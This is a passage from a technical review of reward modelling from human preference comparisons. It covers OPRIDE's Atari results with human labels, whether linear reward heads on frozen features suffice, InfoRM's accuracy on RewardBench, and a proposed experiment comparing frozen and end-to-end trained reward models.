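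OPRIDE also worked with human labels. Fifteen people who had played video games before each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in every game, with 257 in Breakout against 154 for IDRL, and 17.8 in Pong against 15.3. These agents learn from images, so the result doesn't depend on simple hand-made features. The experiment also used far more labels than the ten in the robot tasks.

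### Frozen and trained features

None of these experiments compares a linear head on frozen features with a fully trained reward model, which would be the most direct test of the linear assumption. They all use trained features. In OPRIDE, the two reward networks share those features, so their disagreement can't reflect information that the shared layers have dropped.

Zhang and colleagues defend their focus on the last layer by citing earlier work on classifiers, where refitting only that layer on better labels often gave good results, even for networks trained on noisy or misleading data. This suggests that a trained network's hidden states can contain the right information even when its final weights are wrong. But the last-layer reading of the linear theory requires the hidden states to be good enough in a network that has not been trained on any comparisons, and the classifier results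 don't show that.

InfoRM provides some evidence that the way features are trained matters. For all four language models, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of a standard reward model's on held-out helpfulness comparisons from the same source as the training data. On RewardBench, which uses different comparisons, it was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate. InfoRM also has a nonlinear head, so the features may not be the only cause. But two reward models can fit comparisons like those in the training data equally well and still differ on new ones, and an uncertainty formula that takes one model's features as given doesn't account for this.

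A direct test could reuse the gold-reward experiment. Researchers would fit a linear head on the frozen pre-trained model and train a second reward model end to end on the same comparisons. They would then optimise a policy against each reward model and measure both models' errors on the new responses. If more comparisons stopped reducing the frozen model's errors but kept reducing the other's, the frozen features would be limiting accuracy. If both had similar errors, developers could use the frozen model and keep a feature map that doesn't depend on the labels, as the linear confidence bound requires.
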